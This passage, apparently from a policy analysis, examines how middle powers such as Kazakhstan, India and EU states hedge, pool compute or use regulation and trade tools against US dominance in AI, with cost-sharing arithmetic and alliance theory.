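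The UAE has bandwagoned with the United States in advanced AI while hedging in many other areas. China remains one of its largest trading partners, and Emirati mobile operators use Huawei equipment. Using a single label for a country's whole foreign policy would miss this difference.

India's decision to sign is harder to interpret. When it joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presented the agreement as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Less than four months later, Indians experienced dependence on the United States through the order to Anthropic.

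India gave up little by joining the San Francisco Declaration. It had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a border clash with China killed twenty Indian soldiers, and it had kept Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021. Those decisions were costly, and India made them in response to China's behaviour, when there was no American coalition to join. India also remains in the BRICS group with China and Russia and buys Russian oil and weapons. Its accession is best understood as a signal that committed it to little, from a country that was already wary of Chinese technology and continues to hedge among the great powers. Membership could become a larger commitment if the declaration's working groups agree on controls that Indian companies would find costly to follow.

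### Kazakhstan joins both sides

In June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. Three weeks later, on 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other governments founded China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. At the conference that opened there the next day, President Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and began his speech in Mandarin. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October 2026, found that no other Pax Silica member had joined the Chinese organisation.

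Kazakhstan has good reasons to deal with both the United States and China. It shares a long border with China. Oil makes up about half of its exports, so it wants new industries, and its AI plans depend heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published. The government has also signed framework agreements with an American developer for a $10 billion data-centre complex at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, where it hopes to run 100,000 AI chips.

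Kazakhstan is hedging in the full sense, since it has something to lose with each power. Its two signatures alone commit it to little. The supercomputers and the Ekibastuz project are much larger commitments, and they make it more dependent on the United States in AI than its equal treatment of the two organisations suggests.

Washington considered making it harder for states to hedge. On 14 August Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The story, reposted as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), said that countries that also joined China's framework would lose their place in the American one. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes officials as writing, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated and did not name China, and the department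 refused to discuss it.

There is no public sign that the department sent the letter. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* said Washington was signalling that membership of both might not be possible. In late October, RUSI still listed Kazakhstan as a member of both. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

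The threat in the draft was also rather weak. Kazakhstan would lose some prestige and perhaps some investment if it were expelled from a non-binding framework, but leaving China's organisation would offend a powerful neighbour. Refusing export licences for the Ekibastuz chips would hurt Kazakhstan far more than expulsion. But the United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals, which chipmakers need and China would gladly buy, and a country that could not get Nvidia chips would have good reason to approach Huawei.

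## Can middle powers build a counterweight together?

A middle power that doesn't want to depend on either AI leader can try to build its own AI, alone or with other countries. This is balancing in the full sense, because it adds capability. Ministers usually call it "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can keep using no matter what a foreign supplier decides.

Middle powers start a long way behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites Stanford University's estimates that private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI.

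National projects are far smaller by comparison. In 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion for its AI mission and Canada set aside C$2 billion for computing. Britain gave its Sovereign AI unit up to £500 million to invest in start-ups, much as a venture capital firm would. Japan's Noetra, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and factories. It plans to run about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and expects its main robotics model around 2030.

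But spending is an imperfect guide to results. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the public frontier with far less reported investment. South Korea makes groups of domestic companies compete for state support, and its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. None of the Korean models matches the best American or Chinese models, but few countries have achieved as much relative to what they spent.

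### What the joint projects amount to

Canada and Germany launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance on 14 February 2026. The founding announcement, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026), includes promises to expand secure computing and reduce their dependence on others, but no budget. In September, the two governments committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026), a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that works on safer designs for advanced AI. They also support Cohere, a Canadian developer that merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026). So far the alliance consists mostly of the two governments backing the same organisations,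 and it has no frontier model.

Europe has made more progress in computing. EuroHPC, an EU agency, pools European and national money to buy supercomputers that its members' researchers can use. Canada joined on 30 October, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The agency's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter as many as xAI installed in Memphis in 2024.

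The EU also wants up to seven much larger data centres, which it calls gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 it opened a tender offering up to €10 billion of EU and national money, which it hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the amount actually committed at about €1 billion. Most of the EU's contribution would come late. According to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*, the three largest sites would each get €200 million in the first phase and €800 million in the second, by which time each would need at least four times as many chips as Europe's most powerful AI centre. If that centre is JUPITER, each site would have about 100,000 chips, as many as xAI had in 2024, although the chips would be much faster.

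The €20 billion that the EU announced for gigafactories in February 2025 probably included private investment from the start, since the European Commission describes it as money it would mobilise for a public-private partnership. Brookings may therefore be wrong to complain that the public commitment has shrunk since then. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October the Commission, having received no bids, moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. That is a better reason for doubt, but still weak evidence, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days.

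The newest project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), comes closest to a shared frontier developer. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says it will create a research laboratory using public computing capacity and private investment. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, less than the five American companies spend in a day, and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

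Other European money is spread more thinly. *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that nineteen EU states are taking part in an industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* that 80 companies presented about 30 projects, worth just over €3 billion in total, at the Paris summit where EFAI began. That averages about €100 million per project, which could pay for useful applications but not for a competitor to OpenAI.

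The timetable is also a problem. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports an EU envoy's warning on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, which would end between November 2027 and May 2028. By then, EFAI would have been running for 14 months at most, and the first gigafactories, which Brookings expects around mid-2028, would probably not have opened. The envoy's deadline is only a guess, but these projects would miss even a slightly later one.

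Nearly all of them also need American chips. Brookings says Washington might respond to a middle-power coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or using its security ties to discourage members. It also notes that the State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica objected to "duplicative initiatives" in general terms. An official in Berlin or Tokyo could reasonably wonder whether that phrase covered a joint laboratory with other American allies.

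### Who would pay?

Even a project that would benefit every member can fail if each hopes the others will pay, as Britain and France found in the 1930s. Suppose ten states could build a joint model for 100 units of money, and the model would be worth 15 to each. If they split the cost equally, each pays 10 for a net gain of 5. But if every state can use the model for free once it is built, a state that pays nothing gains the full 15.

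| States that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | – |
| 9 | 11.1 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 15 |
| 6 | 16.7 | −1.7 | 15, if the six went ahead |

The model is worth paying for only if at least seven of the ten states share the cost, so up to three can benefit without paying. If exactly seven pay, none of them has a reason to leave, because the project would collapse and the state that left would lose its 0.7. The other three have no reason to join. But all ten would prefer to be among the three that don't pay. If each state independently had a 70% chance of paying, the project would fail about 35% of the time, even though its success would leave all ten better off.

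If the group excludes non-payers, a state that stays out gets nothing, while an eighth state that joins seven others gains 2.5 and lowers the cost for the rest. All ten should therefore pay. Brookings recommends a rule of this kind, which it calls "contribution for access", under which members would get rights to shared computers and intellectual property in return for money, technology, energy, data or guaranteed purchases.

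The threat to exclude non-payers may not be believable once the model exists. Giving copies to three non-payers would create 45 units of benefit and cost the members almost nothing, and those three would surely ask. Computing time is easier to withhold, because a chip running Finland's work can't run Portugal's at the same time. This is one reason to begin by pooling data centres, as EuroHPC does.

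Open publication, which many European supporters of sovereign AI want, makes it impossible to exclude states that don't pay. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain back open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth to build capability that no ally could fund alone. One compromise would be to give members the model first and publish it a year later. If the delayed model were worth only 4 to a non-payer, each of the ten states would still do better by paying and gaining 5.

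Exclusion does not stop an AI leader from buying members off, as Qin did with its rivals' coalitions. The project would collapse once four states left. The first would want more than the 5 units it was gaining, but each departure raises the remaining members' costs and shrinks their gains, so the next three would accept a little over 3.9, 2.5 and 0.7. The leader could therefore offer chips or favourable licences worth about 12 units to wreck a project that would bring its members a net benefit of 50. A contract with penalties for leaving would make buying members off more expensive.

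All this assumes that the joint model is worth 15 to each state. If members could download a Chinese model worth 11, the joint one would add only 4 each, or 40 in total, and they shouldn't spend 100 on it. Brookings accepts that cheap Chinese models weaken the case for another general-purpose model, and would focus on AI for factories and infrastructure instead. China is strong there too, and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore favours areas such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

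### Could suppliers use chokepoints as leverage?

A country may not need its own frontier model if the countries leading in AI need something that only it can provide. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. If the United States restricted access to its models, these countries could in theory withhold supplies in response.

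A refusal to sell new ASML machines would take years to be felt fully, because chip factories could keep using the ones they already have, at least while they had spare parts. Many of those machines are in Taiwan, which would suffer before American AI companies did. A halt in Korean memory shipments would disrupt AI chip production within months. Micron, an American company, also makes this memory but could not quickly replace its two larger Korean rivals. A halt at TSMC would do the most damage, both to Taiwan and to the United States.

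A threat is credible only if the state making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Suppose withholding supplies would cost a country 25 units in lost sales and American retaliation, and have a 50% chance of restoring its access to American models. The country should do it only if access is worth more than 50 units (25 ÷ 0.5). If several suppliers acted together and raised the chance of success to 90%, that threshold would fall to about 28. Chokepoints are therefore more useful to a coalition than to any one member, but the members have to keep withholding supplies while they lose money.

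The United States could retaliate severely. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, and American export rules apply to some foreign equipment that contains American technology. Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack, so it could hardly risk a serious quarrel over AI. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. The Netherlands has already accepted limits on ASML's sales to China, largely at American urging, which makes a Dutch embargo on the United States hard to imagine.

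Withholding supplies can still work when the stronger side does it. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. The Netherlands would have far more to lose from a dispute with Washington than China had from this one.

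Pressure that works once may not work again. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) cites Japan's 2019 decision to restrict exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Lithography machines are much harder to copy than chemicals, so ASML's position is safer. But a threat to withhold them would give the United States a strong reason to pay for an alternative, however long it took.

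Liu nevertheless wants countries with different specialities to form small coalitions, so that no single country has too much leverage over the others. Brookings doesn't want suppliers to use their positions to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats. The two approaches may differ less in practice than they seem. American officials already know who makes the machines and the memory, so they would learn little from an open threat, and it would invite retaliation. A chokepoint is probably most useful for deterring a long cutoff, since a supplier that had already lost access would have less to lose by responding.

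### Build, or buy and adopt?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers should not try to develop frontier AI but can still lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. It warns against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives" and recommends that they secure lasting access to imported models and find a profitable bottleneck in the AI economy.

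Economic history gives this view some support. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the benefits of their innovations since 1948, while most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, a country that uses it well could gain much more than it pays to American companies. But innovators keep so little partly because competitors copy them, and a supplier with a model nobody could match might charge much more.

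The foundation published its argument in February 2026, four months before the American order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's newest models. It had already asked what contracts and institutions could guarantee access, and the order made that question harder to answer. *Locked in*, published in November by the British think tank IPPR, adds that the United States has asked AI developers to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute. Britain has close ties to Washington, so if it can't count on access, few countries can.

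How much that matters depends on what a country would have left after a cutoff. In the earlier example, suppose a state could spend its 10 units on adopting American AI and gain 20 while access lasted, compared with 15 from the joint model. If a cutoff would eliminate the whole gain, the joint model is the better choice once the chance of a cutoff exceeds 25%. If the state could keep half the gain by switching to an open-weight model, that threshold would rise to 50%. A cheap fallback can therefore be a better investment than a frontier laboratory, provided the state controls enough chips to run the open-weight model.

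IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, and advises it to manage its dependence on American frontier models by working with other middle powers that bring real capability. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) expects no middle power to break the leaders' dominance, but thinks a group could bargain better with AI companies, which want customers' trust and stable computer systems. Neither approach would require the group to match OpenAI, but it would need enough computing power, customers and technical knowledge that others would lose by ignoring it.

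Brookings proposes a more ambitious effort in physical and industrial AI. It estimates that a credible version would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that existing European and national funding programs could supply only tens of billions. It suggests joint EU borrowing, but changes to the EU's budget and revenue need every member's consent, and members still compete to host the computers and have their own companies lead. Japan and South Korea have their own disputes over trust and technology transfer.

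Brookings's proposal to use public purchasing is more practical. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Spending 1% of that on AI systems from the coalition's suppliers would come to €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for all the gigafactories over their lifetime. Much of that money is already in the authorities' budgets. Hospitals and railways might have to buy worse products for the sake of independence, so Brookings wants to start with buyers to whom security and legal control already matter. Trade rules limit such favouritism but have exceptions for security.

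Brookings contrasts two earlier European projects. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft, its own funding and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for shared European cloud services, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The gigafactories are closer to Airbus in one respect, because public bodies may support them by buying computing time, which Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes as guaranteed demand. But each will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and the tender calls for a mainly market-driven business, so their operators will also have to find private customers, some of whom may want to run American models on the computers.

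## Can rules, standards and institutions check American AI power?

Joint laboratories and data centres add to a group's own strength. Governments can also try to restrain a stronger state through law, regulation, international institutions or economic measures. Scholars call this *soft balancing*, as distinct from *hard balancing* through arms and military alliances.

Scholars proposed the idea of soft balancing because no military coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The political scientist T.V. Paul noted in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that by 2004 the United States accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending. Yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia had neither allied against it nor greatly increased their own spending. Paul argued that none of them feared conquest, because most had nuclear weapons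 and Washington had been careful not to help separatists in China, India or Russia. But they disliked Washington's readiness to invade countries without UN approval, and they opposed it by means cheaper than a military buildup.

Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, defined these means as institutions, economic statecraft and diplomacy that "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military dominance. Paul had in mind limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the UN, whose members hint that they might later form real alliances. He expected soft balancing under three conditions:

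1. The leading state's behaviour worries other powers but does not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty.
2. It provides economic and security benefits that they can't easily replace.
3. It can't easily retaliate, because their opposition is discreet or doesn't challenge it militarily.

Early attempts to check American power through the UN had modest results. In 1999 Russia and China kept the UN from approving NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but NATO went ahead without approval. In 2003 the lack of UN approval led many potential allies to keep their troops out of Iraq, which made the occupation harder for the United States but did not prevent the invasion.

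### Balancing or ordinary disagreement?

Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, called soft balancing "much ado about nothing", because the behaviour seemed identical to ordinary diplomatic friction. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, listed four other reasons a government might obstruct the United States: it wants to make money, it has a security problem in its own region, it thinks a particular American policy is wrong, or it can win votes by opposing Washington.

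Brooks and Wohlforth then examined the best-known cases of supposed balancing against the United States. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization links China, Russia and several Central Asian states. Its members mostly agreed about terrorism, and after September 2001 they supported the American campaign in Afghanistan, although commentators often described the organization as a counterweight to American power. Russia sold arms to China and India more to save its shrinking arms industry than to counter the United States. Speeches about a "multipolar world" are weak evidence of balancing, since a leader who only wants votes or a better bargain can make the same speech just as easily.

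Weaker states have sometimes restrained the United States without arms, though Brooks and Wohlforth were right to ask for better evidence. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American governments worked from 1898 to 1936 to establish a norm against military intervention. American marines left Nicaragua in 1933 and Haiti in 1934, and in 1936 the United States signed an agreement not to intervene in its neighbours' affairs. The Depression and the cost of the occupations also contributed. The effort took nearly four decades, and American troops landed in the Dominican Republic again in 1965.

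This debate suggests a two-part test. A measure counts as soft balancing if its makers aim to reduce the leading state's power. That aim is more plausible if they would not have taken the measure against a weaker state and if they make a real sacrifice to take it. The measure succeeds if American companies or officials then change their behavior. The table lists six candidates.

| Measure | Who takes part | What it binds |
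|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 EU members | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU |
| EU technology-sovereignty package | The same 27, if they adopt it | Mainly public buyers and their suppliers |
| International technical standards | National standards bodies and company engineers | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | Nobody |
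| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Nobody, since its promises are voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 states | Member governments, but not American companies |

### Europe's rules for AI and large platforms

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the law two purposes, addressing AI's risks and positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally". The second sounds a little like balancing, but Europe would probably have regulated AI even if the best developers had been European. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law covers France's Mistral as well as OpenAI and Google.

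The law influences how American companies document and test their models, but it doesn't stop them from training better ones in the United States. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Commission's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models assess and report serious risks. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

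The EU has since postponed part of the law through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Most rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The amendment also bans some further uses and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Its supporters cited the need to protect Europe's competitiveness, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

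American pressure does not explain the details of the delay very well, although American officials had complained about EU digital rules for years. The postponed rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers, remain in force. If Washington had dictated the changes, one would expect the duties on general-purpose models to have been postponed instead.

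The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a separate EU competition law, comes closer to limiting American power. It applies to very large online platforms, most of them American. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give rival AI services access to Android features and share its search data with competitors. In July it fined Google about €890 million under the same law. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the Commission's measures on Android and Search "de facto forced technology transfer" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026).

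Greer was exaggerating, but orders like these could move data and customers from a leading American company to its rivals. The Commission says its aim is fair competition, and the orders might most benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which also want Android users. Because both companies are American, that would weaken Google without weakening the United States.

Companies can also respond to rules by withholding products. Apple did not offer its upgraded Siri AI in the EU at launch and blamed the Digital Markets Act, according to *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. The Commission replied that the law did not prevent a launch and that it had refused Apple an 18-month exemption. Europe's main leverage is access to about 450 million customers, but that fails if companies would rather give up those customers than comply.

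### The sovereignty package

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a technology-sovereignty package that includes laws on cloud services, AI and chips. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would rate cloud and AI systems on a four-level scale of sovereignty and security. The aim is to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" for sensitive public work, and to reduce the risks of relying on countries outside the EU. GMF observes that Europeans have adopted the approach that Western governments used against Huawei and applied it to the United States.

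This is the clearest case of an intention to reduce American power. The EU would hardly need the scale if American suppliers were weak or easy to replace, and public bodies might have to pay more for a worse service. However, the intention is to reduce American power over Europe specifically. Moving a Lyon hospital's records to a French cloud makes the hospital harder to threaten, but it doesn't make American AI less capable.

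The package has had no measurable effect on American companies so far. GMF expects many of its provisions to apply only after President Trump leaves office in January 2029. Buyers could act sooner, and they gained a good reason to when an American order shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models in the same month as the package.

### Technical standards

Standards are detailed specifications, such as how to test a system for errors or what records to keep. They matter when a law refers to them. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so the engineers who write the standard settle much of what the law means in practice.

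Europe's AI standards have been slow to arrive. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and its code of practice doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that standards do.

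International standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically take about three years to write a standard. At the pace Mozilla measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow roughly ninetyfold in that time. A standard for record-keeping might still be useful by then, but a test of what a model can do would probably be out of date. American companies also help write international AI standards, and an American organisation runs the secretariat of the main committee. These standards are mostly meant to improve safety and ease trade, and none has visibly reduced American power.

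China tried a more confrontational approach in 2003, when it announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a few Chinese companies that held the technical details. The United States objected, Intel threatened to stop supplying the chips, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. A country with a large market can impose its own standard on foreign companies only if it can do without their products for a while.

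### The UN and the Paris Call

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue in August 2025. The panel is meant to give all governments, including those with few experts of their own, a shared assessment of the evidence, but it can't set rules. In February 2026 the assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Many American allies voted in favour, which is better evidence that they want reliable information than that they are balancing against the United States.

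The first dialogue took place in July 2026. The American delegation argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). There is no sign that the meeting changed American policy. The UN's climate panel is a reasonable guide to what the AI panel might achieve. Since 1988 the climate panel has made the science much harder to dispute, but governments still decide how much to cut emissions.

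The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is narrower. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

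The Paris Call fails the first part of the test, because American companies volunteered for it and would be unlikely to join a scheme meant to weaken them. It could still make other countries less dependent on what the US government chooses to tell them. In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. If outside testing under the Paris Call gave French or Canadian experts similar access, their governments would have earlier warning of a new capability, but a company can always decide that testing abroad isn't appropriate.

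### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the six measures led by China, America's main rival in AI. Its 29 founders signed the agreement in July 2026, and Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam joined soon after. None of the 37 members belongs to NATO or the EU. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population.

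China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation's aim as international cooperation and AI development that is "beneficial, safe and fair". A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The organisation plans to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. Neither SESEC nor the ministry mentions a budget or any power to penalise members. The most concrete offer so far is 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries, which CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) attributes to the AI conference that opened the day after the signing.

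China's motives probably include reducing American influence. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of several years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing AI rules. Most other members have a simpler motive, which is economic interest by Brooks and Wohlforth's standards. Togo or Laos, for example, can get training and perhaps cheap equipment without giving up anything American.

WAICO may matter more as a sales channel than as a rule-maker. If it matches governments with Chinese suppliers, and those suppliers' equipment follows Chinese specifications, members could end up with Chinese standards without voting for them. SESEC leaves open whether that will happen.

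So far, no American company has changed its behaviour because of WAICO. Washington does not seem to have punished WAICO's members either. The chip-licence requirements of November 2026 covered three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, but also Singapore and Thailand, which are not members.

### American counter-pressure

The Trump administration has treated European digital rules as an attack on American companies, whatever their purpose. In December 2025 the EU fined Elon Musk's X €120 million for breaking its law on online content. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained, pointing out that the trade deal reached that July contained language against discrimination, according to Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). A few days later his office threatened fees or restrictions on European companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens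 to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the companies it named, including the German software company SAP and Mistral. Mistral is Europe's best-known AI developer, so a dispute over soft balancing through regulation could damage one of the few companies Europe would need for hard balancing.

The pressure extends beyond Europe. In April 2026, Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). His office was investigating all three under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair.

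Trump went further in June. A day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes American companies' digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). After the Google fine in July, he promised another Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff. The Commission answered that it would work with Washington to calm the dispute (Euronews, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

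These threats are powerful because the EU has far more trade at stake than it can collect in fines. It exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. At that volume, each extra percentage point of tariff would come to €5.3 billion a year, about six times the Google fine, although American buyers would pay much of it.

Threats seem to work best against smaller partners. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. The EU, by contrast, fined both X and Google despite repeated warnings, and is now considering a 3% tax on digital services as part of its draft budget for 2028 to 2034 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*). The State Department rejects any such tax, and Ireland opposes it too (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European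 tax on Big Tech*). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, claimed "broad support" for it on 26 November (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*). But new EU revenue needs every member's consent, so Ireland could block the tax alone.

The tax also shows why motive matters. Its main purpose is to fund the budget. It would collect €300 million on every €10 billion of taxed revenue, and American companies could pass some of that on to European customers. Washington may regard the tax as hostile, but it would barely reduce American power in AI.

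### Does soft balancing buy time?

Pape warned that soft balancing could lay the basis for hard balancing. Paul's later article, *Soft Balancing Institutions and Peaceful Change*, suggests that soft balancing is closer to a replacement for hard balancing, because war has become costlier and institutions stronger, leading states to rely more on diplomacy than on arms and alliances.

Rules can allow more time for hard balancing only if they slow the leader or help the followers catch up. In the earlier example, a leader that doubled its capability every four months opened a tenfold gap in about 18 months. If EU rules slowed that leader by 5%, the gap would take about six weeks longer to open. If they also slowed the European follower by 5%, the delay would shrink to about four weeks, which is not enough time for Europe to build a large data centre.

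The sovereignty package could contribute more, because public bodies required to avoid a foreign kill switch would become steady customers of European cloud and AI companies. The package would then help pay for the joint computing projects that Europe is already planning. China is doing both kinds of balancing at once, and would keep building frontier models whether or not WAICO existed. Most of WAICO's other members, and most EU members acting alone, cannot afford hard balancing in AI, so they use rules and institutions instead.

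Paul's three conditions help to explain why states are cautious even with the substitute. American chips, cloud services and military protection are hard to replace, as the second condition requires. But the third condition, that the dominant state cannot easily retaliate, does not hold, because EU fines and taxes are public and the United States can respond with tariffs.

The first condition is also becoming doubtful for a few countries. Paul argued that states turn to hard balancing only when they fear for their sovereignty, and Danish intelligence has warned that the United States might use force against allies. Denmark can't easily act on that fear, because it relies on the United States for much of its defence.

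## What do allies fear when one partner dominates AI?

Many weaker partners in an alliance have a milder version of Denmark's problem. They may fear *abandonment*, when an ally withholds support or access they count on, and *entrapment*, when an ally draws them into a conflict they do not want. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) explains why a government that reduces one of these risks usually increases the other.

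### Snyder's dilemma

When a government firmly supports its ally, the ally has less reason to look for another partner, but it may take more risks because it expects help if things go wrong. Holding back can restrain the ally, but the ally may then decide that the alliance is worth little and leave.

How a government handles this depends on which partner needs the other more. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more, and its ties with Britain by getting the British to promise more. Snyder's explanation is that France depended more on Russia than Russia did on France, while Britain depended more on France than France did on Britain. Vague promises give a government more bargaining power over its ally, but firm ones are better at deterring an enemy, so no policy does both well.

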